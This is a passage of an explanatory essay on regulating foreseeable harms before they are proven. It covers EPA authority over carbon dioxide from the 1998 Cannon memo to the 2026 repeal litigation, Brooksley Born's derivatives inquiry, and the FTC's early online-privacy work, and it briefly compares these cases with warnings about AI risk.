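The Clean Air Act provisions covering the two risks both let the EPA act on danger it could reasonably anticipate, without proof that people had already been hurt. The evidence on lead was harder for opponents to dispute. Refiners who doubted that gasoline put lead into children had to explain why lead levels in children's blood rose and fell with gasoline sales every summer and winter. Doubters of the CFC forecast could question the growth rate, the atmospheric model or the value of preventing a cancer in 2070, and no observation available in 1987 could settle those arguments.

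Regulating on the basis of measured harm, however, meant acting late. Henderson's 1925 warning was a forecast, and by the time the EPA had good data to confirm it, Americans had been breathing leaded exhaust for half a century. Waiting to measure the harm from CFCs would have caused a similar delay, and their effects continue for a century after emissions stop.

People who warn of severe harm from advanced AI are mostly in the position of the ozone team, since the worst of what they predict has not happened. Their case is harder in one respect, because no theory of how an AI system would cause a catastrophe is as settled as the chemistry behind the ozone warnings. Chemists could test the reaction between chlorine and ozone in a laboratory and measure CFCs building up in the air each year, so only part of the ozone argument depended on projection.

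Governments agreed to halve CFCs on the basis of the forecast, but they adopted stronger measures only after scientists had measured ozone loss. Research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987 linked the ozone hole to chlorine, too late to affect the text of the protocol. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated middle latitudes. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in London in 1990 governments agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000.

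## The 1998 EPA legal opinion on carbon dioxide

The EPA could regulate CFCs because Congress had written a provision about the ozone layer, but Congress never wrote a comparable one about climate change. In April 1998, Jonathan Cannon, the EPA's general counsel, concluded that the Clean Air Act already covered carbon dioxide, the gas that contributes most to global warming. The opinion did not require anyone to act, and the Clinton administration never acted on it, but outside groups cited it in a petition. The EPA refused the petition, which led to a Supreme Court ruling, and from 2010 the agency set limits on greenhouse gases, first from cars and later from power plants and oil wells. In February 2026, it repealed the finding behind the vehicle limits and said it had never had the authority Cannon described.

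### DeLay's request

The United States had agreed to cut its emissions under the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, but the Senate opposed the treaty almost unanimously. President Bill Clinton did not submit it to the Senate for approval and promised not to implement it in the meantime. Many Republicans suspected that the EPA would implement it anyway.

A leaked working paper seemed to confirm this. David Doniger, a climate lawyer in the EPA's air office, had written it for officials from several departments who were discussing energy policy. He argued that the agency could already control four pollutants from power stations: nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide, mercury and carbon dioxide. The EPA regulated the first three but had never claimed authority over carbon dioxide. On 6 March 1998 a trade newsletter, Inside EPA, reported on the paper.

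Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House who had run a pest-control business and once called the EPA the "Gestapo of the government", brought the paper to a budget hearing that month. He read the sentence about the four pollutants to Carol Browner, the EPA's administrator, and asked whether she agreed. Browner had not commissioned the paper and had seen it only after the leak, but she said she agreed. DeLay asked for a legal opinion. Cannon, who later taught at UVA Law, told the school's website that Browner turned to him in the row behind her and said her counsel would provide one.

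Browner could have replied that the agency was still studying the question, but her answer made its position public before the lawyers had written it down. Cannon then drafted the opinion with Alexandra Teitz and another attorney in his office, and with Gary Guzy, a member of Browner's staff who later succeeded Cannon as general counsel. Lawyers know it as the Cannon memo. Cannon has since written that it could just as well be named after Browner, Teitz, Doniger or even DeLay, and that luck contributed to its success.

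### The argument from the text

The opinion, dated 10 April 1998, separates the question of whether carbon dioxide is an "air pollutant" from the question of whether the EPA has made the finding it needs before it can regulate the gas.

Cannon concluded that carbon dioxide met the Act's definition of an air pollutant, which covers any physical, chemical, biological or radioactive substance that enters the outside air. DeLay had objected that plants need carbon dioxide to live, but Cannon pointed out that the EPA already regulated sulphur dioxide and fine particles, which also have natural sources. The Act's section on research also listed carbon dioxide alongside ordinary pollutants.

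The definition alone did not give the EPA power to limit emissions. For cars, section 202 of the Act requires the administrator to set standards for any air pollutant that, in the administrator's judgement, contributes to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Lawyers call that judgement an endangerment finding. Congress had defined "welfare" to include effects on climate, so a finding was clearly possible, but no administrator had made one. Administrations of both parties put it off because a finding would require the EPA to set standards.

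Guzy defended the opinion before two House subcommittees in October 1999. He went further than Cannon, saying that the statute was unambiguous on the point and that Congress did not have to name a pollutant for the EPA to regulate it. Cannon had not expected the memo to last, because the agency had no plans to make a finding.

### The petition and the reversal

Two weeks after Guzy's testimony, the International Center for Technology Assessment, a small non-profit in Washington, and eighteen other organisations filed a rulemaking petition asking the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles under section 202. Cannon recalled to UVA Law that the petitioners cited the memo and argued that the agency had already decided it had the authority.

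Browner's EPA did not answer the petition because it feared a fight with the Republican Congress and the fossil-fuel industry. Browner has said that the agency could have made the finding but the White House did not want it to. After George W. Bush won the 2000 election, Browner published the petition for public comment in the last days of the Clinton administration. The outgoing officials risked nothing by doing so, and they left the petition for their successors to decide. The public soon submitted some 50,000 comments.

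Bush had promised as a candidate to limit carbon dioxide from power stations, but dropped the promise in March 2001. In August 2003 a new general counsel, Robert Fabricant, withdrew Cannon's opinion and concluded in *EPA's Authority to Impose Mandatory Controls to Address Global Climate Change* (Fabricant, 2003) that the Act did not authorise the agency to regulate to address climate change. The EPA denied the petition at the same time, relying on Fabricant's opinion and adding that even if it had the power, using it at that time would be unwise.

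The denial was a final decision, so opponents could challenge it in court and have judges examine the EPA's reasons. Nobody could have sued over Cannon's memo, since it bound no one. While the petition went unanswered, the groups could complain only of delay, and judges usually give agencies a good deal of time. Massachusetts, eleven other states, several cities and a number of environmental groups sued over the denial. One of the lawyers was Doniger, by then back at the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group whose lawsuit had set the EPA's ozone deadline.

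### Massachusetts v. EPA

The challengers lost in the appeals court in 2005 but won in the Supreme Court in April 2007, by five votes to four. According to Vican, Cannon and colleagues (2025) in *Foundations of the Endangerment Finding*, the Court's two main holdings were that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act's broad definition, and that the EPA must answer the scientific question of endangerment unless the uncertainty is too great for it to form a judgement. The EPA could not refuse to answer on the grounds that it preferred another policy.

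Justice Antonin Scalia joked in his dissent that the majority's definition would cover everything airborne, "from Frisbees to flatulence". He argued that the definition's opening words, "air pollution agent", mean a substance must first be an agent of air pollution. In his view, the EPA could reasonably take air pollution to mean pollution of the air people breathe near the ground, and leave out the build-up of carbon dioxide high in the atmosphere.

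It is unclear how much Cannon's memo contributed. The majority found the Clean Air Act's text unambiguous, and environmental groups had been making the same textual argument before 1998. They might have petitioned, sued and won without the memo. Cannon was right to credit luck, since one justice's vote decided the case.

But the memo did help answer the government's argument from the Supreme Court's 2000 tobacco ruling. The FDA had lost that case partly because it had told Congress for decades that it had no power over cigarettes, and Congress had passed laws on that understanding. The majority in 2007 answered that the EPA had no such history, since it had never disclaimed authority over greenhouse gases before 2003 and had affirmed it in 1998. If Browner had given DeLay the safer answer and denied any authority, the EPA would have acquired the kind of record that helped defeat the FDA.

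An opinion like this can therefore help outsiders even when the officials who wrote it never use it. Petitioners can cite the agency's own position, which is harder for the agency to dismiss than an outside argument. A later administration that disagrees has to reverse the position openly and give reasons, which courts can review. This approach requires an outside group with the money and patience for years of litigation, and a court willing to hear the case. Massachusetts had to show that it was losing coastline to the rising sea before the Supreme Court would consider its claim.

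### Burnett's email and the 2009 finding

After the ruling, the EPA's administrator, Stephen Johnson, had to decide whether greenhouse gases endangered the public. Jason Burnett, the associate deputy administrator, coordinated the work. Staff drafted a finding that the gases did, and in December 2007 Burnett emailed it to the White House budget office for review. White House officials did not want to receive the document and asked Burnett to withdraw the message. He refused, and they left the email unopened. Burnett resigned in June 2008 and described the episode to Congress.

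In July 2008 the EPA published much of the staff's analysis as a request for public comment, without a finding. Johnson wrote in an introduction that the Clean Air Act was the wrong law for the problem. But the analysis was now public, and the next administration did not have to start over. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor who had been a principal drafter of the winning Supreme Court briefs, joined the EPA early in 2009. The agency proposed a finding that April and adopted it in December.

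In 2009, the EPA found that six greenhouse gases together endanger the health and welfare of present and future generations, and that emissions from new American vehicles contribute to that pollution. For both findings it took a precautionary view of the word "endanger", citing Ethyl Corp. v. EPA, a 1976 appeals court decision that upheld the agency's first limits on lead in gasoline. It refused to weigh whether people could adapt to a warmer climate, whether regulation would work, or the benefits of burning fuel, because in its view only danger was relevant under the statute.

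The finding was much harder to reverse than Cannon's opinion. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2012. Two groups later petitioned the EPA to reconsider it, and the agency refused under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Attacks on EPA's Finding*; the same court rejected their lawsuit in 2023. Trump's first administration disliked the finding but only weakened the standards based on it, probably because repealing the finding would have meant defending a scientific case in court.

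### Whether Congress should have decided

The main objection to Cannon's opinion is that elected legislators should decide whether to remake the country's energy use, and that he relied on a definition written in 1970 to give the EPA that power. Fabricant made this case most fully, writing that an agency "properly awaits congressional direction on a fundamental policy issue such as global climate ...".

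Fabricant relied mostly on what Congress had done since. Its climate laws of 1978, 1987 and 1990 called for research, diplomacy and policy proposals. When Congress overhauled the Clean Air Act in 1990, a Senate committee's bill included carbon dioxide standards for cars, but the provision was gone before the full Senate voted. Cannon had relied on the research section that mentions carbon dioxide, which the EPA also used for Energy Star. That section describes "nonregulatory" measures and expressly does not authorise controls. For the ozone layer, the other global problem, Congress had written separate powers and provided for international agreements.

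Fabricant also argued that the Act's regulatory tools were unsuited to carbon dioxide. One of the main tools is a national limit on the concentration of a pollutant in the air, which each state must meet. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for 50 to 200 years, by Fabricant's figures, and spreads evenly around the globe. The whole world would therefore either meet a limit or exceed it, regardless of what any one state did.

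Congress wrote the Clean Air Act to cover "any" air pollutant, included climate in its definition of welfare, and told the EPA to act when it could reasonably anticipate harm. The Supreme Court majority in 2007 accepted that the legislators may not have foreseen global warming, but thought they had used broad language so that new science would not make the law obsolete. The tobacco case also differed because the FDA's own reasoning would have forced it to ban cigarettes, whereas the EPA would only have to set emission standards and give manufacturers time to develop the technology.

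The argument about machinery has some force, and the Supreme Court has accepted part of it. In 2014 it held that "air pollutant" does not include greenhouse gases in every section of the Act. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it ruled that the agency could not set power-plant limits by assuming that utilities would switch from coal to cleaner sources. It applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims power over a matter of vast economic and political importance. Both rulings narrowed what the EPA could do but left the 2007 decision standing.

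Congress did not settle the matter. The House passed a climate bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2010 the Senate rejected a resolution to cancel the endangerment finding by 53 votes to 47. In 2011 the House voted to take away the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases, but the Senate did not agree. In those years there was no majority in both chambers for creating a new programme or for abolishing the EPA's. When Congress is deadlocked, the agency's lawyers set the policy by choosing how to read the law. Critics are right that this gives unelected lawyers a great deal of influence, but Fabricant had the same influence when his opinion ended the prospect of regulation for several years without a vote in Congress.

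### The repeal

In March 2025 the EPA's new administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that the agency would reconsider the finding. At a panel two months later, reported by Vican and colleagues, the climate scientist Philip Duffy said that overturning it on scientific grounds would be extremely difficult. Heinzerling discussed the legal arguments the EPA might try instead.

In August 2025 the EPA proposed repealing its finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public, on both scientific and legal grounds. The scientific case cited a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited for a critical review. A federal judge later ruled that the department had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership in setting up the group. The final rule of 12 February 2026 kept only the legal grounds and no longer relied on the report. According to Harvard's environmental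 and energy law programme, the agency gave three reasons: the Clean Air Act does not cover pollutants without direct local or regional effects, emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and regulating them is costly and futile. The rule also removed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles.

The first reason is close to Fabricant's but relies on newer cases. The EPA cited *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright* (2024), as Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains. In *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide the meaning for themselves. In 2007 the dissenters, not the majority, wanted to defer to the EPA. None of the five justices in that majority is still on the Court.

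The futility argument looks weaker, so the strength of the repeal depends mainly on the legal claim. American action alone would not have saved the ozone layer either, and the Supreme Court majority in 2007 noted that agencies do not usually solve large problems in one step. In 2012 the appeals court agreed that the EPA did not have to consider whether regulation would work when it judged whether a danger existed.

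If the courts accept that claim, Harvard EELP notes, future administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Act. A general counsel could not withdraw a Supreme Court ruling the way Fabricant withdrew a predecessor's opinion. In this sense, the repeal is more ambitious than the 2003 reversal, which led to a precedent for the other side.

### The court cases

Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February 2026, the day it was published. Eighteen young people filed a separate challenge the same day. A coalition of 24 states, with a number of cities and counties, followed in March. Martire's (2026) record of the case, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, lists 25 states that asked to join in defence of the repeal, along with the American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups.

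The case has moved slowly. According to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), the court declined in April to schedule the main written arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions. In July many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause. They complained that the EPA had replaced the analysis behind its futility argument between the proposal and the final rule, so nobody could comment on the new version. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects that they hope to keep the case open until a new president takes office in 2029. Such complaints are normal in these cases, though delay would suit the challengers.

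According to Johansson's *GHG Standards Repeal* (2026), the court had not ruled by early December 2026. On 17 September, the EPA had repealed most of its carbon limits on power plants, and a separate group of cases over that rule was pending in the same court.

Lawyers on both sides expect the vehicle case to go to the Supreme Court. Jeff Holmstead, who headed the EPA's air office when it denied the petition in 2003 and now works at the law firm Bracewell, said an appeals court win might be "the worst possible outcome" for the administration because the administration wants a ruling from the justices (Bracewell 2026). If the justices agreed with the appeals court's result, they might see no need to take the case, and the 2007 precedent would remain in force.

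The repeal has also complicated the government's position in climate lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the EPA's power over greenhouse gases ruled out such suits under federal common law. Oil companies now want protection from similar suits under state law, including one by Boulder, Colorado. The Justice Department supports them, arguing that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA the country's main regulator of these emissions. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, points out that this argument is hard to reconcile with the EPA's denial that it has the power to regulate them. The department addresses the problem in a footnote to its brief, noting that the EPA had not yet repealed its findings for power plants and other fixed sources.

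## Brooksley Born and over-the-counter derivatives

On 21 April 1998, eleven days after Jonathan Cannon signed his opinion on carbon dioxide, Brooksley Born, another Clinton appointee, argued with her colleagues over how far an old statute reached. Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that oversees futures markets. She wanted to ask the public whether the agency's rules for a fast-growing kind of private financial contract still made sense. The heads of the Treasury, the SEC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, opposed her and, unlike the EPA's critics in the carbon dioxide dispute, won over both chambers of Congress. Within six months, Congress had suspended the agency's power to make new rules on these contracts, and in 2000 it removed most of that power.

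### Swaps and the law on futures

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, a currency or an interest rate. *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998), Born's testimony to a House committee, gives the example of a company that has borrowed at a variable interest rate and fears that rates will rise. In an interest rate swap, the company pays a bank a fixed rate and the bank pays the company the variable rate. If rates rise, the bank's payments cover the company's extra interest. Someone without a loan can sign the same contract to bet on interest rates.

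The company could protect itself in much the same way with futures, which are standardised contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Futures trade on an exchange that publishes prices. Its clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and pays if either defaults. Traders must put up money, called margin, and add to it when prices move against them. In an over-the-counter (OTC) deal, two parties negotiate privately and each bears the risk that the other cannot pay. They can fit the contract to their needs, and nobody else has to know it exists.

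Dealers reported outstanding interest rate and currency contracts with a notional value of $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, two and a half times the total at the end of 1994. Notional value is the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, so it greatly overstates what they stand to lose. Two firms that swap the interest on $100 million never exchange the $100 million. One official estimate put the contracts' worth at about 3% of their notional value, or some $860 billion.

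The Commodity Exchange Act gave the CFTC sole authority over futures, on or off an exchange, and generally banned off-exchange futures unless the agency exempted them. The Act did not clearly define a futures contract, and whether swaps were futures was unsettled. In 1992 Congress let the CFTC exempt swaps without answering that question. The agency did so in January 1993, on conditions it later described in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998). The exemption covered individually negotiated swaps between sophisticated parties who relied on each other's credit. It did not cover standardised swaps, or any that went through a clearinghouse or an exchange-like trading system. The CFTC kept its power to punish fraud and manipulation in exempt swaps.

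### Born's reasons for asking

Born had practised derivatives law for more than twenty years when she took over the CFTC in 1996, soon after several scandals. Orange County in California had gone bankrupt after speculating with public money, partly in OTC derivatives. Procter & Gamble had accused the bank Bankers Trust of fraud over swaps. Government auditors counted 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives, and in 58% of them found concerns about how dealers had sold the contracts. Born said in a 2009 FRONTLINE interview, *Brooksley Born*, that the CFTC learned of the Bankers Trust case only because customers sued. Dealers did not have to keep records for the agency or report their trades to it, so it had few ways to detect the fraud it was supposed to punish.

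Born told FRONTLINE that she had considered ignoring the market, suing the largest banks for breaking the terms of the exemption, or asking questions. She chose to ask questions, and her staff drafted a concept release. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group, Deputy Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers reportedly called to say that thirteen bankers in his office were warning her "you will cause the worst financial crisis since World War II". Born gave a milder account in Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss*, recalling that Summers complained and mentioned pressure from industry lobbyists.

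### The April meeting

The dispute came to a head in the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of the Treasury secretary and the chairs of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. An unidentified person took nine pages of notes by hand, which the Clinton presidential library released in 2014. Nobody knows how closely the notes follow the speakers' words.

Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, said the financial community was "petrified", and warned that if Born published her questions the Treasury would declare that the CFTC had no jurisdiction (Project On Government Oversight, *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*). Arthur Levitt of the SEC thought it would be a problem for the CFTC to go ahead without the other agencies. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, feared that the business would move to London. He recalled a consensus in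 1992 to "avert eyes & let it continue", according to notes quoted in Bloomberg Businessweek's *Top Clinton Aides Blew a Chance to Avert the Financial Crisis* (2014). Born asked why reviewing her agency's own regulations should cause uncertainty, and was angry that someone had leaked her draft.

Rubin told Born he did not disagree with the substance of what she was doing, and suggested that the agencies' lawyers meet to find a safer way. Born took this as a request not to uphold the law. She later told Stanford Magazine that she had asked to see the legal analysis behind Rubin's view of her jurisdiction and never received it.

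### Seventy-five questions

The CFTC issued the release on 7 May by three votes to one. Its 75 numbered questions asked how the market had changed since 1993, whether the exemption should now extend to standardised swaps, and whether the agency should allow clearinghouses. They also asked whether dealers should have to hold minimum capital, keep records, report trades or explain risks to customers, and whether industry bodies could do the job instead. The agency said it had no result in mind and that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts. The dissenting commissioner, Barbara Holum, agreed that a review was appropriate but thought some of these subjects might not suit an OTC market.

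Within hours, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns" in their *Joint Statement* and said they "seriously question the scope of the CFTC's jurisdiction". They added that they were prepared to seek legislation.

### How a question could threaten a contract

Futures law helps explain the Treasury's alarm. A futures contract made off an exchange without an exemption was illegal, and a court might refuse to enforce it. If the CFTC could regulate swaps, presumably they were futures. The 1993 exemption protected customised swaps, but dealers had since standardised many swaps, and those might have no protection. A company that had lost $50 million on a swap would have a motive to tell a judge that the contract was void. Treasury lawyers predicted a tsunami of such lawsuits, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Swaps tied to a single company's shares were the most exposed,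 because Congress had banned futures on single stocks in 1982 and had given the CFTC no power to exempt them.

Born replied that the release left every existing contract unchanged. Her reply settled what the agency would do, but it could not bind a judge in a private lawsuit. Dealers also had reason to see the release as a first step towards calling their contracts illegal, because Born believed much of what the banks feared. In July she told Congress that any swap that was really a future and fell outside the exemption would violate the Act, and in 2009 she said that much of the market had outgrown the exemption's terms.

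Still, the legal doubt about existing swaps came from the statute, and a party losing money on a swap could have raised it in court even without Born's inquiry. The CFTC's economists looked for market disruption and for business moving abroad, and found neither. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, wrote in an email that on the Treasury's reasoning "we could never discuss possible regulation of any market". Congress could have removed the legal risk by confirming that existing swaps were valid. The Treasury's bill offered temporary relief for those linked to shares, but it also stopped the CFTC from making rules about new ones. Levitt told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2014 that regulating new derivatives and leaving old ones alone "would have been the right thing to do". He still thought Born's inquiry would have destabilised the market, though she had promised that any new restrictions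 would apply only to new derivatives.

Dealers also had money at stake, having just earned a record $2.35 billion from OTC derivatives in a single quarter. Rubin, who had run Goldman Sachs and later joined Citigroup, told the official inquiry into the 2008 crisis that he had not opposed regulating derivatives but that the industry's resistance was insurmountable. Born thought some of her opponents were free-market purists and others wanted to keep the big banks happy.

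Greenspan's argument about London was reasonable in principle, since two banks can sign a swap in any city. But the London Clearing House had applied to the CFTC for permission to clear swaps, so at least one London institution wanted American approval.

### Jurisdiction and the offer of a joint inquiry

Born's critics had a better case on jurisdiction than her testimony suggested. She told the House committee on 24 July that the Treasury's position was simply wrong, and quoted a 1994 letter in which the Working Group had told Congress that the CFTC could always tighten its exemptions. The letter is awkward for Greenspan and Levitt, who were both members at the time, but agencies cannot create jurisdiction by agreeing that it exists. A year later, Williams (1999) briefed a colleague at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives* and called the law "unclear",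 which seems right. The Baseline Scenario's *What Did Robert Rubin Think About Derivatives?* (2010) cites a former Treasury official who said that Rubin favoured regulation but did not want the CFTC to do it.

The other complaint was that Born would not work with her colleagues. Rubin had offered talks between lawyers, and she published sixteen days later. Jim Leach, who chaired the House banking committee and was trying to arrange a settlement, accused her of sending him "a dismissive reply through the press" (InvestmentNews). Rubin later called her approach strident, and some of Born's friends heard sexism in such descriptions. The best evidence in her favour was a letter of 11 March 1998 in which Rubin, writing for the Working Group, declined to conduct a broad review of how dealers sold derivatives. Auditors had recommended the review, but Rubin wrote that each agency would "continue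 to decide its appropriate role". He opposed a joint study in March and wanted a joint approach in April, after one agency had decided to act alone. Born might have tested his offer by accepting it, which would have delayed her by a few months at most, but she could also reasonably have expected the talks to achieve nothing.

The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC now asked Congress for a standstill. The House version would have required the CFTC to get the Treasury secretary's permission before proposing a rule on swaps, while the SEC and the Treasury's own banking regulators stayed free to write theirs. Born objected that this would end her agency's independence and leave nobody able to act in an emergency. In her Senate testimony (1998) she quoted Greenspan's remark from the previous week that he had "no doubt derivatives losses will mushroom" in the next downturn. That summer the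 CFTC voted unanimously to suspend work on new rules until Congress returned after New Year, except in an emergency, but the other agencies still pressed for a law.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment pool for wealthy clients), nearly failed in September. It had used borrowed money to bet on small price differences between similar securities, and prices moved sharply against it after Russia defaulted on its debt in August. The fund held derivatives with a notional value of about $1.25 trillion, a thousand times its capital according to Born's *The Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management L.P.* (1998). If it had failed, the largest dealers would all have faced losses at once. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought them together, and they put in $3.6 billion of their own money to take over the fund.

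Regulators had little information about the fund. The CFTC received reports of its futures on exchanges, but no federal agency received reports of its OTC positions, and the banks that lent to it did not know how much it owed the others. Born had asked about most of these problems in May, when she sought public comment on reporting, capital, margin and dealers' internal controls. The comment period was still open when the fund collapsed, because the CFTC (1998) had extended the deadline to 13 October. Two days after the deadline, Born said in a speech that she had begun without a fixed view, but the episode had convinced her that the market clearly needed more transparency.

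That same month, although the crisis seemed to prove Born's point, Congress used a clause in a spending law to bar the CFTC from making new rules on swaps for six months.

The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management succeeded without public money and the markets recovered, so dealers could tell Congress that the fund was an anomaly. Born's opponents had been promoting a bill since June, while she had only a list of questions, so in Kingdon's terms the only finished solution in October 1998 was the standstill in their bill. The Working Group then described the episode as a problem of hedge funds and careless lenders, to be remedied by better disclosure and credit checks. It left swaps to a separate study under the agencies that had opposed Born.

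The politics had changed little by the time the group reported on the fund. In an April 1999 memo to Clinton titled *Report of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets on Hedge Funds*, Rubin wrote that directly regulating hedge funds would not be "realistic in the current political and regulatory climate". He also wanted recommendations that every agency would sign, which nearly gave the most reluctant member a veto. Greenspan would not endorse even a proposal for more reporting by the unregulated affiliates of brokerage firms. Douglas Elmendorf, a White House economist, suggested that the report stress the pace of financial innovation. He was unsure how true that was but called it "a convenient argument because it absolves us of regulating badly in the past".

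### The Commodity Futures Modernization Act

The White House informally asked Born about a second term. She declined because she saw no prospect of achieving anything on derivatives, and she left in June 1999. That November the Working Group, which now included a new CFTC chair, unanimously recommended changing the Act to remove the legal doubt (*President's Working Group on Financial Markets Releases Over-the-Counter Derivatives Report*). It proposed excluding financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the CFTC's authority. It also proposed allowing clearinghouses and electronic trading for swaps, both of which Born had asked about. Williams noted in his memo that the report left open who would regulate the market if the need arose.

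Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000, and Clinton signed it on the 21st. It excluded most OTC financial derivatives from the CFTC's powers, barred the SEC from writing its own rules for swaps, and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied. The law set back Born's effort more than a change of leadership could have, because a new chair who shared her concerns could have reissued her questions but would have lacked the authority to act on the answers.

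### Would action in 1998 have limited the 2008 crisis?

The notional value of OTC derivatives worldwide rose from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. These derivatives included credit default swaps, in which one party promises to pay another if a borrower defaults. The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold swaps on $79 billion of mortgage-related investments without setting aside nearly enough money to cover them. When the housing market fell, AIG's customers demanded cash that it did not have, and the government rescued it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the 2000 Act was a "key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Born was a member of the commission, and its four Republican members dissented.

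If AIG had been required to post margin or hold capital against its swaps from the beginning, it could not have sold so many. If dealers had reported their trades, regulators would have known in 2007 who depended on AIG. The 1998 release included both ideas, but it was only a first step. The CFTC would still have had to propose a rule, answer comments and defend itself in court over whether swaps were futures. It would probably have finished under President George W. Bush, whose appointees had little interest in such rules. Credit default swaps, still a small market in 1998, might have escaped the rule by being treated as insurance. Most of the losses also began with bad mortgages and with banks that relied on short-term borrowing, which the CFTC did not oversee. Born told FRONTLINE that she had not foreseen a collapse on that scale.

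A successful release would probably have made the crisis somewhat smaller and less confusing, but would not have prevented it. The 2000 Act may have done more harm than the defeat of 1998, because credit default swaps grew large only after the Act, when no federal agency had the power to write rules for them.

Congress reversed course in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Standardised swaps now generally have to go through clearinghouses and, where possible, trade on regulated platforms. Dealers must register, hold capital and report their trades. The CFTC oversees most of the market, and the SEC oversees the part tied to individual securities. Gary Gensler chaired the CFTC while it wrote most of the new rules. He had backed the 2000 Act as a Treasury official, and he later took up AI in finance at the SEC. Leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, had agreed on similar requirements in 2009,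 which weakened the old argument that business would move to London. By 2014, Bloomberg Businessweek reported, some American banks were routing swaps through overseas affiliates to avoid the CFTC's rules, and a bill in Congress would have weakened the agency again.

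## How the US Federal Trade Commission took up online privacy

The October 1998 spending law that barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps also gave the FTC new power over websites that collect information from children. By then, the FTC had spent three and a half years asking questions about online privacy, a subject no statute had assigned to it. It later became the main American privacy regulator, working mostly under Section 5, the old ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

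### Varney, Medine and the 1996 workshop

Christine Varney, previously secretary to President Clinton's cabinet, joined the Commission in 1994. In a speech to privacy specialists in November 1995, *Privacy in the Electronic Age*, she said that businesses could cheaply store and reuse a record of every online transaction, and that this trail of data "poses an incredible risk to personal privacy". Her warning was a forecast, as nobody at the FTC had yet counted what websites collected. In a 1996 speech, she noted that the agency was getting no complaints about banks disclosing customers' records.

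Varney recalled at a 2000 hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *To Review the Federal Trade Commission's Survey of Privacy Policies* (2003), that some of her fellow commissioners had told her in 1995 that privacy was not a consumer protection issue. She argued, partly on commercial grounds, that the new market needed privacy to grow because people would not buy from websites they distrusted. This framing mattered because the FTC has a duty to keep markets honest but no general duty to protect civil liberties.

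David Medine, the FTC's associate director for credit practices, led the staff work on online privacy. The agency already had some experience with personal records because it enforced the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which limits what credit bureaus may do with people's files. Medine's staff held a first workshop in April 1995 and ran an email discussion list that had drawn more than 2,000 messages by the following summer.

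The second workshop, on 4 and 5 June 1996, brought together advertisers, banks, software companies, state officials and privacy campaigners. Janlori Goldman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, showed a web page that displayed her email address, the make of her computer, her browser and the site she had just left. Few users then knew that websites could obtain this information.

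Robert Pitofsky, the FTC's chairman, credited Varney with having "sensitized us to these issues" and acknowledged some concern about how privacy fitted Section 5. But he promised that the agency was not preparing "any government rules, guidelines or otherwise", according to the FTC's *Public Workshop on Consumer Privacy on the Global Information Infrastructure* (1996). Brooksley Born's similar assurance two years later did not calm her opponents, but the FTC's audience was easier to reassure. The agency's reading of Section 5 put no existing contracts in doubt, and the internet companies of 1996 were small compared with the swap dealers.

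Varney left the workshop opposed to early regulation. She assumed that government should step in only where the market had failed or an important public goal required it, that regulators moved too slowly for a fast-changing industry, and that people could learn to protect their privacy through the internet itself. She hoped companies would compete to offer privacy protection. Privacy advocates at the workshop were less sure that voluntary codes would work without legal remedies.

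### Surveying the websites

In July 1997 the agency sent the chairmen of the two commerce committees in Congress a plan that, according to Medine's later testimony, included a report on self-regulation by June 1998 (FTC (1998)). While the survey for that report was under way, Medine told a House subcommittee that if progress proved inadequate, "appropriate alternatives may need to be explored" (FTC).

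For the report, Landesberg, Levin and colleagues measured websites against principles that a government study first set out in 1973. Under these principles, a company should tell people what it collects (notice), let them refuse further uses (choice), let them see and correct their records (access) and keep the data safe (security). From 9 to 20 March 1998, forty staff members visited 1,402 commercial sites. The main sample was a random selection of 674 American sites likely to interest consumers. Smaller samples covered health, retail, financial and children's sites, and another covered 111 of the most popular sites.

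The staff defined disclosure broadly enough to include a line such as "Click here to be on our mailing list" as well as a full privacy policy. Even so, only 14% of sites in the main sample disclosed anything, although 92% collected personal information. About 2% had a full policy. Among the most popular sites, 71% made a disclosure, but their operators had known from press reports that the FTC would be looking.

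Of the 212 children's sites, 89% collected personal information from children, and only three required a parent's consent first. One site asked children whether they had received gifts of stocks or savings bonds, and from whom. The staff also had to count as a disclosure a statement reserving the right "to do whatever we want" with the information.

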